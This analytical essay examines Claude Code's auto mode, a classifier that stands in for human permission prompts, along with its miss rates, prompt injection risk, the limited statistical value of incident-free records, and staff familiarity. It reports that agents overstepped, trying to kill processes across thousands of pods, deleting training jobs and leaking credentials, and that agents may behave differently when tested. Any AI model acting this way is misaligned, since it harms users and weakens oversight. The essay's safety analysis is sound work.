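Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company that uses Claude Code, hated approving permission prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions outright. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story on Anthropic's product site, the staff engineer Kai Zhou started building a replacement for the prompts. His prototype sent each pending action to a small AI model, approved the routine ones automatically, about 90% of the time, and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou shelved the project when auto mode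 shipped.

Anthropic was addressing the same tension among Claude Code users in general. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands that no narrow allow-rule covers, go to a classifier, itself a language model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first pass errs toward blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings a person back in.

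Anthropic has published several measurements of how often the classifier is wrong.

| When published | What the classifier judged | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| At launch | 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what the user wanted | Let 17% through |
| At launch | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Let 5.7% through |
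| August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization | Let 12% through, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened it |
| August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Let 11% through |

The 17% miss rate deserves the most attention, though it comes from only 52 actions. These were real cases in which the agent was trying to help and went too far, which is harder to recognize than an attack. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so some of Anthropic's staff were still reading prompts closely enough to refuse them. The set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier's error rate on those is unknown.

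Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but arguably "a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. It intended the feature for people who skipped permissions and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort.

An engineer who turns on auto mode is using a supported setting with published test results, which gives her much more to rely on than she had when she wrote her own exceptions. She is also less likely to ask whether the setting suits her particular work, since a large company seems to have answered that already.

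### The default, and the rule that follows it

In August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from the 14th. Auto mode was already the default inside the company. Business customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

A default reaches people who never considered the matter, as well as those who wanted fewer prompts and would have chosen the feature themselves. Someone who starts using Claude Code under the new default may never learn that it once asked before each command. The engineer who approved everything by reflex could at least compare her habits with a time when she had read the prompts.

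Anthropic also changed what it compared auto mode with. At launch, it presented auto mode as safer than skipping all checks and still recommended isolated environments. In August, it asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The August announcement left out the advice about isolated environments, though it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Neither comparison was with the user the original prompts were designed for, who reads each command before approving it.

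This resembles NASA's shifting comparisons for O-ring damage. But Anthropic hired outsiders to attack the classifier, ran a controlled experiment, and published the error rates along with the decision, rather than relying on an absence of accidents. It acted openly and on stated evidence, as authorized expansion requires, but did less to explain why the original limit was no longer needed. The change was that most people had stopped checking agents' actions. The reason for checking remains, because the company's log shows that agents still attempt harmful actions.

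Written rules change only after practice has changed. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, who says that the AI is now the approver and that "most governance docs still name a human there". He gives no count. Where such a document is still in force, using auto mode is practical drift, even if the classifier does the job better. The engineers see a tool that works, while an auditor or customer who relies on the policy still believes that a person reads the commands. When the company eventually amends the policy to match, the amendment looks like the decision that allowed the practice, even though the practice was already under way.

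### A formalized habit or a better check?

The order of events supports the view that Anthropic formalized a habit. Users first stopped reading permission prompts, wrote exceptions and bypassed the system. Anthropic then built a product for people who had been skipping permissions, and later made it the default for other users. One of its main arguments for the change was the approval rate, which measures the habit.

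The security researcher Johann Rehberger sees the same tendency throughout the industry. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quoted in Willison's (2025) response of the same title, argues that vendors treat model output as reliable and safe although models do not consistently follow instructions. The danger is greatest with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Most of the time nothing happens, and Rehberger argues that organizations then "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". They become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

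Willison, who had been worrying about this for some time, asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. A lack of visible harm misleads the people who grant permissions, as Rehberger argues, and it also leaves those who warn them without an example to cite.

Auto mode only partly fits Rehberger's description. Anthropic doesn't assume that Claude's actions are safe. Auto mode scans what the agent reads for planted instructions, and a classifier checks what the agent does. Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is encouraging, but Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an earlier Claude model, so the result is weaker evidence of safety against attacks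 designed for the current ones. The classifier is also a language model, so a company that relies on it is still trusting a model's output.

The main evidence that Anthropic replaced a broken check with a better one is the experiment with paid testers. In a command-by-command comparison, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Anthropic also lists actions that auto mode prevented in its own staff's sessions. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. If an engineer had left that session running with the prompts off, nothing in Claude Code's permission system would have stopped these actions.

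Auto mode also takes back some of the authority that users had given their agents. While it is on, Claude Code suspends allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code and sends the commands they covered to the classifier. This narrows what an agent can do unchecked for engineers who had written such rules or switched the prompts off, but widens it for those who read every prompt. Whether auto mode formalized a bad habit therefore depends partly on which group one considers, and far more users seem to have been in the first.

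Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence for auto mode's safety than they look. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and some switch back to manual approval for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions even when users review them carefully.

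Anthropic's experiment also didn't test a person who sees only the few requests that matter. The testers who missed the dangerous command saw it among many harmless ones. Zhou's prototype would have filtered out most of those requests and sent the sensitive ones to a person. In auto mode, a blocked action goes back to the agent first, which may find another way or ask the user. The classifier is very likely a better check than a person approving by reflex, but it may or may not be better than a person who gets ten prompts a day and has time to read them. The second comparison matters more for Anthropic's staff, who work on the company's own models and training systems.

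A new run without incident has begun, this time with the classifier as the check. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Zhou now keeps three or four sessions going in parallel, and one of his agents worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. Martin Emde, who works on AI tools for developers at Gusto, said his team can see that auto mode "blocks at the right time", which gives them the confidence to move quickly. The team can judge the blocks because Claude Code shows them, but an action that the classifier wrongly allowed looks like any other step in a successful session unless it does damage that somebody traces back to it.

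## How much does a run without incident prove?

Suppose a team has let its agents work unattended 10,000 times, and nobody has noticed a harmful action. The team can rule out that such actions happen often, but it can't conclude that they never happen. A short calculation shows how often they could still be happening.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single run ends in a failure, meaning that the agent does some kind of harm. Assume for now that p is the same for every run and that the runs are independent of each other. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so they look for the p at which a record this good would occur only one time in twenty:

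(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (*BMJ*, 1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when colleagues reported operations without a death or complication. They credit it to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who asked in a 1983 paper whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. The rule works well when n is above 30.

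After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, 30,000 further runs would bring about nine failures. Anthropic had roughly that many agents at work at any one time in August, so nine failures could occur if each agent did a single run. After a clean series of any length, another series of the same length could bring up to three failures, and one ten times as long could bring up to thirty. A company whose use of agents keeps growing is therefore always relying on a record that is short compared with what comes next.

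These estimates assume that people notice every failure. If they notice only one in five, the record puts a bound on 0.2p, the rate of noticed failures, and the bound on p becomes 3/(0.2n), or 0.15%. The 30,000 further runs could then bring 45 failures, and the team's record would look the same. One in five is an assumption, but a plausible one given how few of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command.

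### Copies, permissions and tests

The rule also assumes the 10,000 runs are independent tests. But the agents are copies of one model and share its flaws. If only certain kinds of task trigger a flaw, repeating the harmless kinds gives the team almost no evidence about it. If the runs covered 100 kinds of task, each repeated 100 times, the team has only about 100 tests for such a flaw, and under the rule up to 3% of all kinds of task could still be dangerous. The failures would probably also come in clusters, because every copy given a task that triggers the flaw on the same afternoon would make the same mistake.

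Engineers of flight software ran into a related problem when they tried to build a reliable system from less reliable programs. Separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the computer took a majority vote. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that if each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than it predicted. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more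 likely to make another fail.

A classifier that checks an agent's actions is a second version in this sense. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one run in 1,000, and the classifier misses one harmful action in ten. If their errors are independent, harm gets through in one run in 10,000. If the same situations confuse both, the classifier could miss nearly every attempt, and harm would get through in about one run in 1,000. They may well share errors, since the classifier's usual mistake is to assume that the user had consented, and an overeager agent could easily assume the same. Clean records don't help much in determining whether the errors are independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, two versions fail together a thousand times more often than independence implies, yet engineers could test them for a hundred years and probably never see a joint failure.

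The permissions change too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. The engineer's agent has run tests in a sandbox 10,000 times, but never with network access. If it had tried to upload a file during those months, the attempt would have failed harmlessly, perhaps without anyone looking into it. When she grants network access, the count of runs with that permission starts at zero, although the next run will feel as familiar to her as the previous 10,000.

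Unlike flight software, an agent built on a language model may behave more carefully when its instructions and surroundings look like a test, so failure-free tests could overstate how safe it is in real work. A record from real work avoids this problem unless the agent also behaves differently in sessions where someone is obviously watching, because that is when people notice the most.

### Carrying a record over to a new model

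Companies replace their models every few months, and staff rarely go back to approving every command when a new model arrives. Suppose the team's 10,000 clean runs were with the old model, and the new one has done 500, also clean. If the team combines the records, the bound for 10,500 runs is 0.029%. If only the new model's runs count, the bound is 0.6%, about twenty times higher.

| Record | Share of failures noticed | 95% upper bound | Failures that 30,000 further runs could bring |
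|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 10,000 runs | All | 0.03% | 9 |
| Old model, 10,000 runs | One in five | 0.15% | 45 |
| New model, 500 runs | All | 0.6% | 180 |
| New model, 500 runs | One in five | 3% | 900 |

The right approach is usually somewhere between adding the two models' records together and starting again, depending on how similar the models are. Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software. They were cautious even about repairs to a single program, because a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A new model changes far more than a repair does, and it may be safer on average but still fail in ways its predecessor never did.

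A company's record of trustworthy models is, on its own, limited evidence that the next one will be trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini considered the argument that past successes show a method is good. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five trustworthy models in a row, the chance that the sixth is also trustworthy is six in seven. To reach 99% on this evidence alone, a company would need 98 trustworthy models in a row, which would take more than 24 years at four models a year. A company does know other things about its new model, from testing it and from how it was trained, which is why the old record deserves some weight. But then its confidence depends on how good that other evidence is, and the staff member who hears "it's the same but better" usually hasn't seen it.

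### Harm too rare to appear in the record

Much of the research on proving reliability is about aircraft, where regulators want catastrophic failures to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli considered a system required to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would fail on average once in about ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take around 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

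Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't help enough, because the gains shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give test data for a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Frequent faults appear early, leaving the rare ones. They cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

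*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were no deadlier than human drivers, who in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if the cars killed no one, they would have to travel 275 million miles, by the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars did sometimes kill people, the fleet would have to cover 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show that they were 20% safer than human drivers. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were no worse than human drivers on that measure.

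A team can soon learn how often its agent breaks the tests or edits the wrong file, because these mistakes happen every week. But it can learn very little from its own experience about how often an agent would leak customers' data or destroy a production database, and these are the events that permissions mainly exist to prevent. A good record on small mistakes is some evidence about large ones, but the two can have different causes. For example, an agent that writes excellent code may still fall for a prompt injection.

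AI companies have the advantage of more data than aircraft makers. If the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August had been independent, fully observed and harmless, the rule would put the failure rate below three in a billion, a figure that Butler and Finelli thought was out of reach. Meeting those conditions is a bigger obstacle than lack of data, because the decisions came from a few models, many belonged to the same sessions, and someone would have had to be able to recognize the harmful ones.

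### The case for trusting a record

A clean record still has value. The bound is the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, and the true rate is probably lower. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate. After a period without failure, that observer should expect an even chance that the next period of the same length will also pass without one. For the team with 10,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 10,000 are clean is one half, and the chance that the next 30,000 are is one quarter. The best estimate for those 30,000 runs is three failures, compared with nine at the bound. The chance of a failure in tomorrow's run is about one in 10,000, so an engineer can reasonably start it without worrying.

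Statisticians have also objected to the rule of three itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that deliberately conservative upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" by using everything one knows. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. A team that combined the 95% bound with pessimistic guesses at how many failures it notices and how much damage they do would get an implausibly high estimate of the risk.

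I think the advice to be candid is right, but it doesn't always favor the agent. Anyone who uses everything known about coding agents has to include Anthropic's log of leaked credentials and attempted database changes as well as good test results. Confidence that goes far beyond the record has to come from something else. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to believe it will probably run for a million. They find that this observer must essentially have believed it before the test began.

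Too much caution can also do harm. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that cars allowed on the road early would improve faster and so save more lives overall, although a bad crash might turn the public against them. Kalra and Paddock similarly point out that rejecting a safe car for lack of proof leaves people exposed to human drivers for longer. Despite their strictness, Littlewood and Strigini accept that a moderately dependable robot surgeon could reduce risk, since human surgeons often fail. The same reasoning favors auto mode where people have stopped reading the prompts.

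People also earn trust through their records. A new employee gets more access after a year without trouble, and few would call this drift. People have come to trust some machines the same way, because statistics on very many copies in use showed that they were reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

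Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do. This is a more useful standard than either trust or suspicion. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also call for specificity, meaning that people should trust each function of a system as much as it deserves and adjust when circumstances change. An engineer with well-calibrated trust might let an agent refactor code all night and still read every command that touches a production server.

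People who tend to trust automation don't necessarily monitor it carelessly. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say that this needs further study.

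Lee and See also distinguish three things that people base trust on: how the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. They report that trust based on several of these tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile. A run without incident is evidence only about how the system has performed.

### When a record justifies more authority

A record without incidents can justify an authorized expansion of autonomy only if it comes from the same model, or one that the company can show to be similar in the relevant ways, doing the same kind of work with the same permissions that the company proposes to allow. For example, ten thousand clean runs in a sandbox are a good reason to stop requiring approval for commands in that sandbox, but they give little support for allowing anything outside it.

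The company also has to know what share of failures it would have noticed. It can measure this by planting harmful actions and counting how many of them are caught by people or monitors. Without that detection rate, the team in the example cannot tell whether its bound is 0.03% or 0.15%. Failures that staff noticed and explained away also have to count, because a team that restarts its count after every incident will always be able to report a run without one.

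The number of clean runs needed depends on the harm. A company with good backups might accept one wrongly deleted folder in 1,000 runs, which takes 3,000 clean runs to support, or 15,000 if people notice only one failure in five. If it would accept a leaked credential only once in a million runs, it needs three million clean runs, or 15 million at the same detection rate. Staff should set the acceptable rate before they look at the record, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever rate it supports.

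Each expansion should also be small enough to build up its own record before the next one. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulation that changes on a schedule as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in conventional engineering, where each small improvement stays in use long enough to build up convincing statistics. They warn that even this can mislead, because strengthening one part of a structure may shift the strain to a part not designed for it. Similarly, an agent that no longer waits for approval of its edits may produce more changes than reviewers can read.

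For the worst harms, no company could collect a long enough record in time to show that the risk is acceptably low. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on the software being that reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry forbade assessors to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for an agent is to keep the production database's password out of its reach, which is as justified after a million clean runs as after ten.

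## Does knowing the models well make staff less careful?

Most engineers trust an agent because they have worked with it every day for months and feel that they know it, rather than because they have counted its runs without errors. The familiarity hypothesis is that this daily use lowers perceived risk faster than it lowers actual risk. A rival explanation is that insiders are bolder because they know more. Newcomers may overestimate the danger until they gain experience, which also teaches them to give an agent clearer instructions and to recognize the tasks it handles badly.

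Suppose an engineer at first believes that one agent run in 100 will do some harm, when the true rate for her work is one in 1,000. Three months later, she directs the agent better and the true rate is one in 2,000. If she now estimates one in 2,000, she has learned the actual risk and is right to give the agent more authority. If she estimates one in 50,000, she is underestimating the risk, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. She feels safer and checks less in both cases, so evidence that experienced people grant more authority doesn't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires measuring the actual risk and comparing it with her estimate.

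### How supervision changes with experience

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. It covered the interactive sessions of everyone who had signed up since September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude's actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had risen gradually to over 40%.

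Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, so they may not have become less vigilant. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and its next stop), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may have a better sense of when to do so.

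That is plausible, but interruptions could also rise for a more mechanical reason. A user who reads the prompts stops a bad command by refusing it, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once she approves everything automatically, she can stop Claude only by interrupting, so her interruption rate could go up even if she caught fewer mistakes. A fair comparison would count both refusals and interruptions.

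People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but most interruptions seem to have been about getting the work done. An interruption can also come too late to prevent harm. An engineer can stop a long series of edits halfway through, but an agent can upload a file before she reads that it is doing so.

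The interruption rate per turn doesn't account for turns getting longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people and found that one prompt from a novice led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. If those numbers applied to new and experienced users, new users would interrupt once in 100 actions and experienced users once in 133. The two studies sorted people differently, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that people can interrupt more turns while stopping a smaller share of the agent's actions.

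Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default that never suited them. The comparison also depends on who keeps using the product. A user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 in the five months between the sign-up date and publication, and people who use it that heavily may have been less cautious from the start.

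*SWE-chat* (2026), an outside study of real users' coding agent sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked, while Claude stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2%. Anthropic had found that Claude asked more often than people interrupted. If the *SWE-chat* figures are closer to ordinary use, supervision depends more on the person than Anthropic's account suggests.

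*SWE-chat* also shows that users who push back on an agent can still miss harm. Even in vibe coding, where the user leaves all the coding to the agent, people often pushed back on what it had done. Yet vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone. A simple explanation is that people object when a program does the wrong thing, and a vulnerable program usually seems to work, though these users may have had less skill or harder projects.

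### What carries over to AI company staff

Most of the people in these studies were customers. Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang".

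Customers interrupted more turns as they gained experience, whereas staff stepped in less often per session. The two figures have different denominators, and the staff figure follows a whole company over four months in which the tools also improved. Still, the most reassuring finding, that automatic approval and interruptions rise together, describes only customers. The public figures for staff show only that they intervene less, which could again mean that Claude needs less help or that people are checking less. The doubled success rate favors the first reading, though that rate depends on Claude's own judgments.

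Some of the customers' experience should apply to staff, who use the same product and presumably found its prompts just as tedious. Staff can also ask the people who built the agent why it did something strange, which few customers can do. But they often work with new models before customers do, so the model they know best may be the one they are about to replace. A wrong guess about the new model may also do more harm, because some staff work on the systems that train and serve Claude for everyone else.

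The February figures are a poor guide to individual staff now that almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode. Automatic approval no longer distinguishes a bold engineer from a cautious one, and it would be more useful to know when each of them turns it off. Vorwerck describes two customers who know the agent well but are still careful about one kind of action. Zhou, the Nuro engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding, goes back to checking by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but doesn't let it approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional story, so they show that familiarity and selective caution can go together, but not how often they do.

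### Knowing the task and knowing the agent

The rival explanation has good support where people know the task. In Anthropic's June study, 15% of sessions rated as novice reached verified success, meaning that they met the user's goal and left hard evidence such as passing tests. For sessions rated intermediate or higher, the figure was 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The people who let Claude do more per prompt were also better at recovering sessions that ran into trouble.

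The study had Claude rate each user's expertise from the transcript, based partly on what the user asked it to verify and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. A careful supervisor therefore counts as an expert almost by definition, so the study can't show that expertise makes people careful.

The expertise in that study is also knowledge of the work itself. Staff at an AI company know the model's habits too, and a person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. In the company's staff study, a security engineer recognized a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", while another employee, who didn't know Git or Linux well, was glad Claude covered the gap. The familiarity hypothesis applies mainly to people like the second employee, who know the agent better than the task they give it.

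PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* makes a similar distinction for medical staff and describes the evidence on experience as conflicting. Clinicians rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but familiarity with the technology can desensitize them, leading them to doubt their instincts and accept wrong advice.

Two experiments with radiologists measured the effect of job experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*,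 nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI had marked aneurysms on some scans that showed none.

| Experience in radiology | Mammograms rated correctly, and the rate when the suggestion was wrong | Scans rated unremarkable without AI, and with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7%, falling to 19.8% | 63.3%, falling to 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, falling to 24.8% | 60.0%, falling to 46.7% |
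| A great deal | 82.3%, falling to 45.5% | 63.3%, unchanged |

Job experience helped in both studies, and in the second it seems to have fully protected the most senior readers, though the percentages for each group are based on only 30 readings. In the first, even the most experienced readers did much worse after a wrong suggestion. The readers had seen only ten correct suggestions before the errors began, far fewer than an engineer sees in a day. But the mammogram system was simulated and almost a third of its later suggestions were wrong, so the figures can't be applied directly to a hospital, let alone to software. Neither study tested the familiarity hypothesis directly, because neither varied how long people had worked with the AI.

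The closest research on this question is Parasuraman and Manzey's review of how people monitor automation, which found complacency in experts as well as novices. They also concluded that simple practice does not cure it. This is evidence against the idea that people learn to watch automation well just by using it for long enough, though it doesn't show that practice makes them worse.

### Nuclear plant workers

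Nuclear power plants are among the best-studied cases of how people who work with a hazard judge its danger. In *Knowledge and Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Employees*, Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (1991) surveyed 236 people from ten professional groups at two Swedish plants. The employees rated the radiation risks of their jobs as about average compared with other risks, and those who knew less about radiation perceived larger risks. *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* surveyed 428 employees at a nuclear plant, who rated such plants as safer than the general public did and thought a serious accident less likely.

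Both results fit the familiarity hypothesis, but they fit equally well with the rival explanation that the workers understood the plant was safe and the public didn't. To find out who was right, one would need to know the actual chance of a serious accident. That is hard to establish from experience, for the same reason that clean runs prove little about rare harm.

It is also uncertain whether knowledge caused the difference. Sjöberg's *Risk perception and credibility* suggests that experts may have formed their view of a risk first and then chosen their field partly because of it. Someone who thinks nuclear reactors are deadly is unlikely to apply for a job at one. The same selection could happen at AI companies, though less predictably, since some people join them because they are worried about AI.

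Perceived risk may also depend on how workers feel about their employer. *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management* (1995), also based on 428 plant workers, found that they considered nuclear power safer the more they trusted and were satisfied with top management. Most participants in the Swedish survey were satisfied with safety at work, but some were not, especially temporary workers hired through outside contractors, who may have known the plant less well or had worse jobs. A permanent employee's confidence may come from trusting colleagues and managers as well as from knowing the machinery, and a risk rating alone can't separate the two.

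### Drivers and mechanics

Driving shows more clearly how repeated use can mislead. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, point out that poor drivers speed and tailgate on trip after trip without an accident, and take this as proof of their skill. In the news, they see accidents happen to other people. These drivers correctly judge the evidence they have, but that evidence is a biased sample.

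The same researchers had applied this to seat belts in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*. Every safe trip rewards a driver for leaving the belt off, because wearing it would have been a small inconvenience with no visible benefit. The researchers estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years and 40,000 trips, the chance of dying comes to about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury to about 33%.

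Slovic and his coauthors gave 79 people, most of them students, the odds of an accident either on a single car trip or over a lifetime of driving. Only 10% of those who saw the single-trip odds thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of those who saw the lifetime odds expected to wear one more. The experiment was a weak test because the single-trip group also read an argument that belts were unnecessary, while the lifetime group read one that they were important. It also measured intentions, not actual belt use. Slovic and his coauthors doubted that the effect would last after many more safe trips.

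An engineer and her company face different levels of risk from the same agent. If one run in 100,000 does serious harm, an engineer who starts ten runs every working day for a year has only about a 2.5% chance of causing any. A company with 30,000 agents has about a 26% chance of serious harm if each agent does a single run. So the engineer's confidence can be reasonable for her own work and still be a bad basis for setting the company's permissions.

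Experience can also leave blind spots. *Facts vs. Fears* describes another study, in which people saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. Some saw a diagram with half of the main causes missing. In one version, the share they assigned to "all other problems" should have risen sixfold, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing causes as lay people. An engineer who knows an agent's usual mistakes well may likewise fail to ask which mistakes are missing from her list.

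The mechanics' experience did little to help them notice what was missing, but it didn't make them worse at it. Their failure therefore supports a more modest claim than the familiarity hypothesis.

### What insiders see

There is good reason to expect insiders to be more careful than outsiders, because they can read internal records of failures, try models before release, and see test results that the public gets late or never. Anthropic's staff, for example, could know about the uploaded access token and the attempted database migrations before anyone outside did. Internal records include rare events that a person almost never sees in their own sessions, so they can correct the biased sample that misleads drivers.

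Slovic and colleagues explain why such records might work. People judge an event as likely if they can easily recall or imagine it, so a vivid incident raises the risk they perceive, sometimes above its true level. A researcher who spends her days provoking a model to misbehave could therefore overestimate how often it does so in ordinary work. But the effect fades with memory. Purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after a quake and then decline. Past events can also limit what people prepare for. Flood plain managers tended to treat the largest recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. Staff who read about a leaked credential may likewise protect credentials carefully but give little thought to harms that nobody has recorded yet.

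This protection depends on who reads the records. An engineer who uses Claude all day becomes familiar with it through her own sessions, most of which go well, while a colleague on a safety team reads the sessions that went badly. If the division of labor keeps them apart, as it did at NASA, the people who grant permissions know the models well but hear little about their failures. Even an engineer who sees the log may take its near misses as signs that the safeguards work, as participants did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. People inside an AI company are therefore unlikely to be equally well informed, and a survey that groups them all as "insiders" would miss the difference.

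### The comparison that would settle it

AI company staff and outside experts did not answer the same questions in any of these studies, such as how often an agent with given permissions will leak a credential or delete data outside its task. Comparing their answers would help, but a difference would not show whether familiarity with the models makes staff less careful, because the group with the lower estimate could be the better informed one, as with the nuclear workers and the public.

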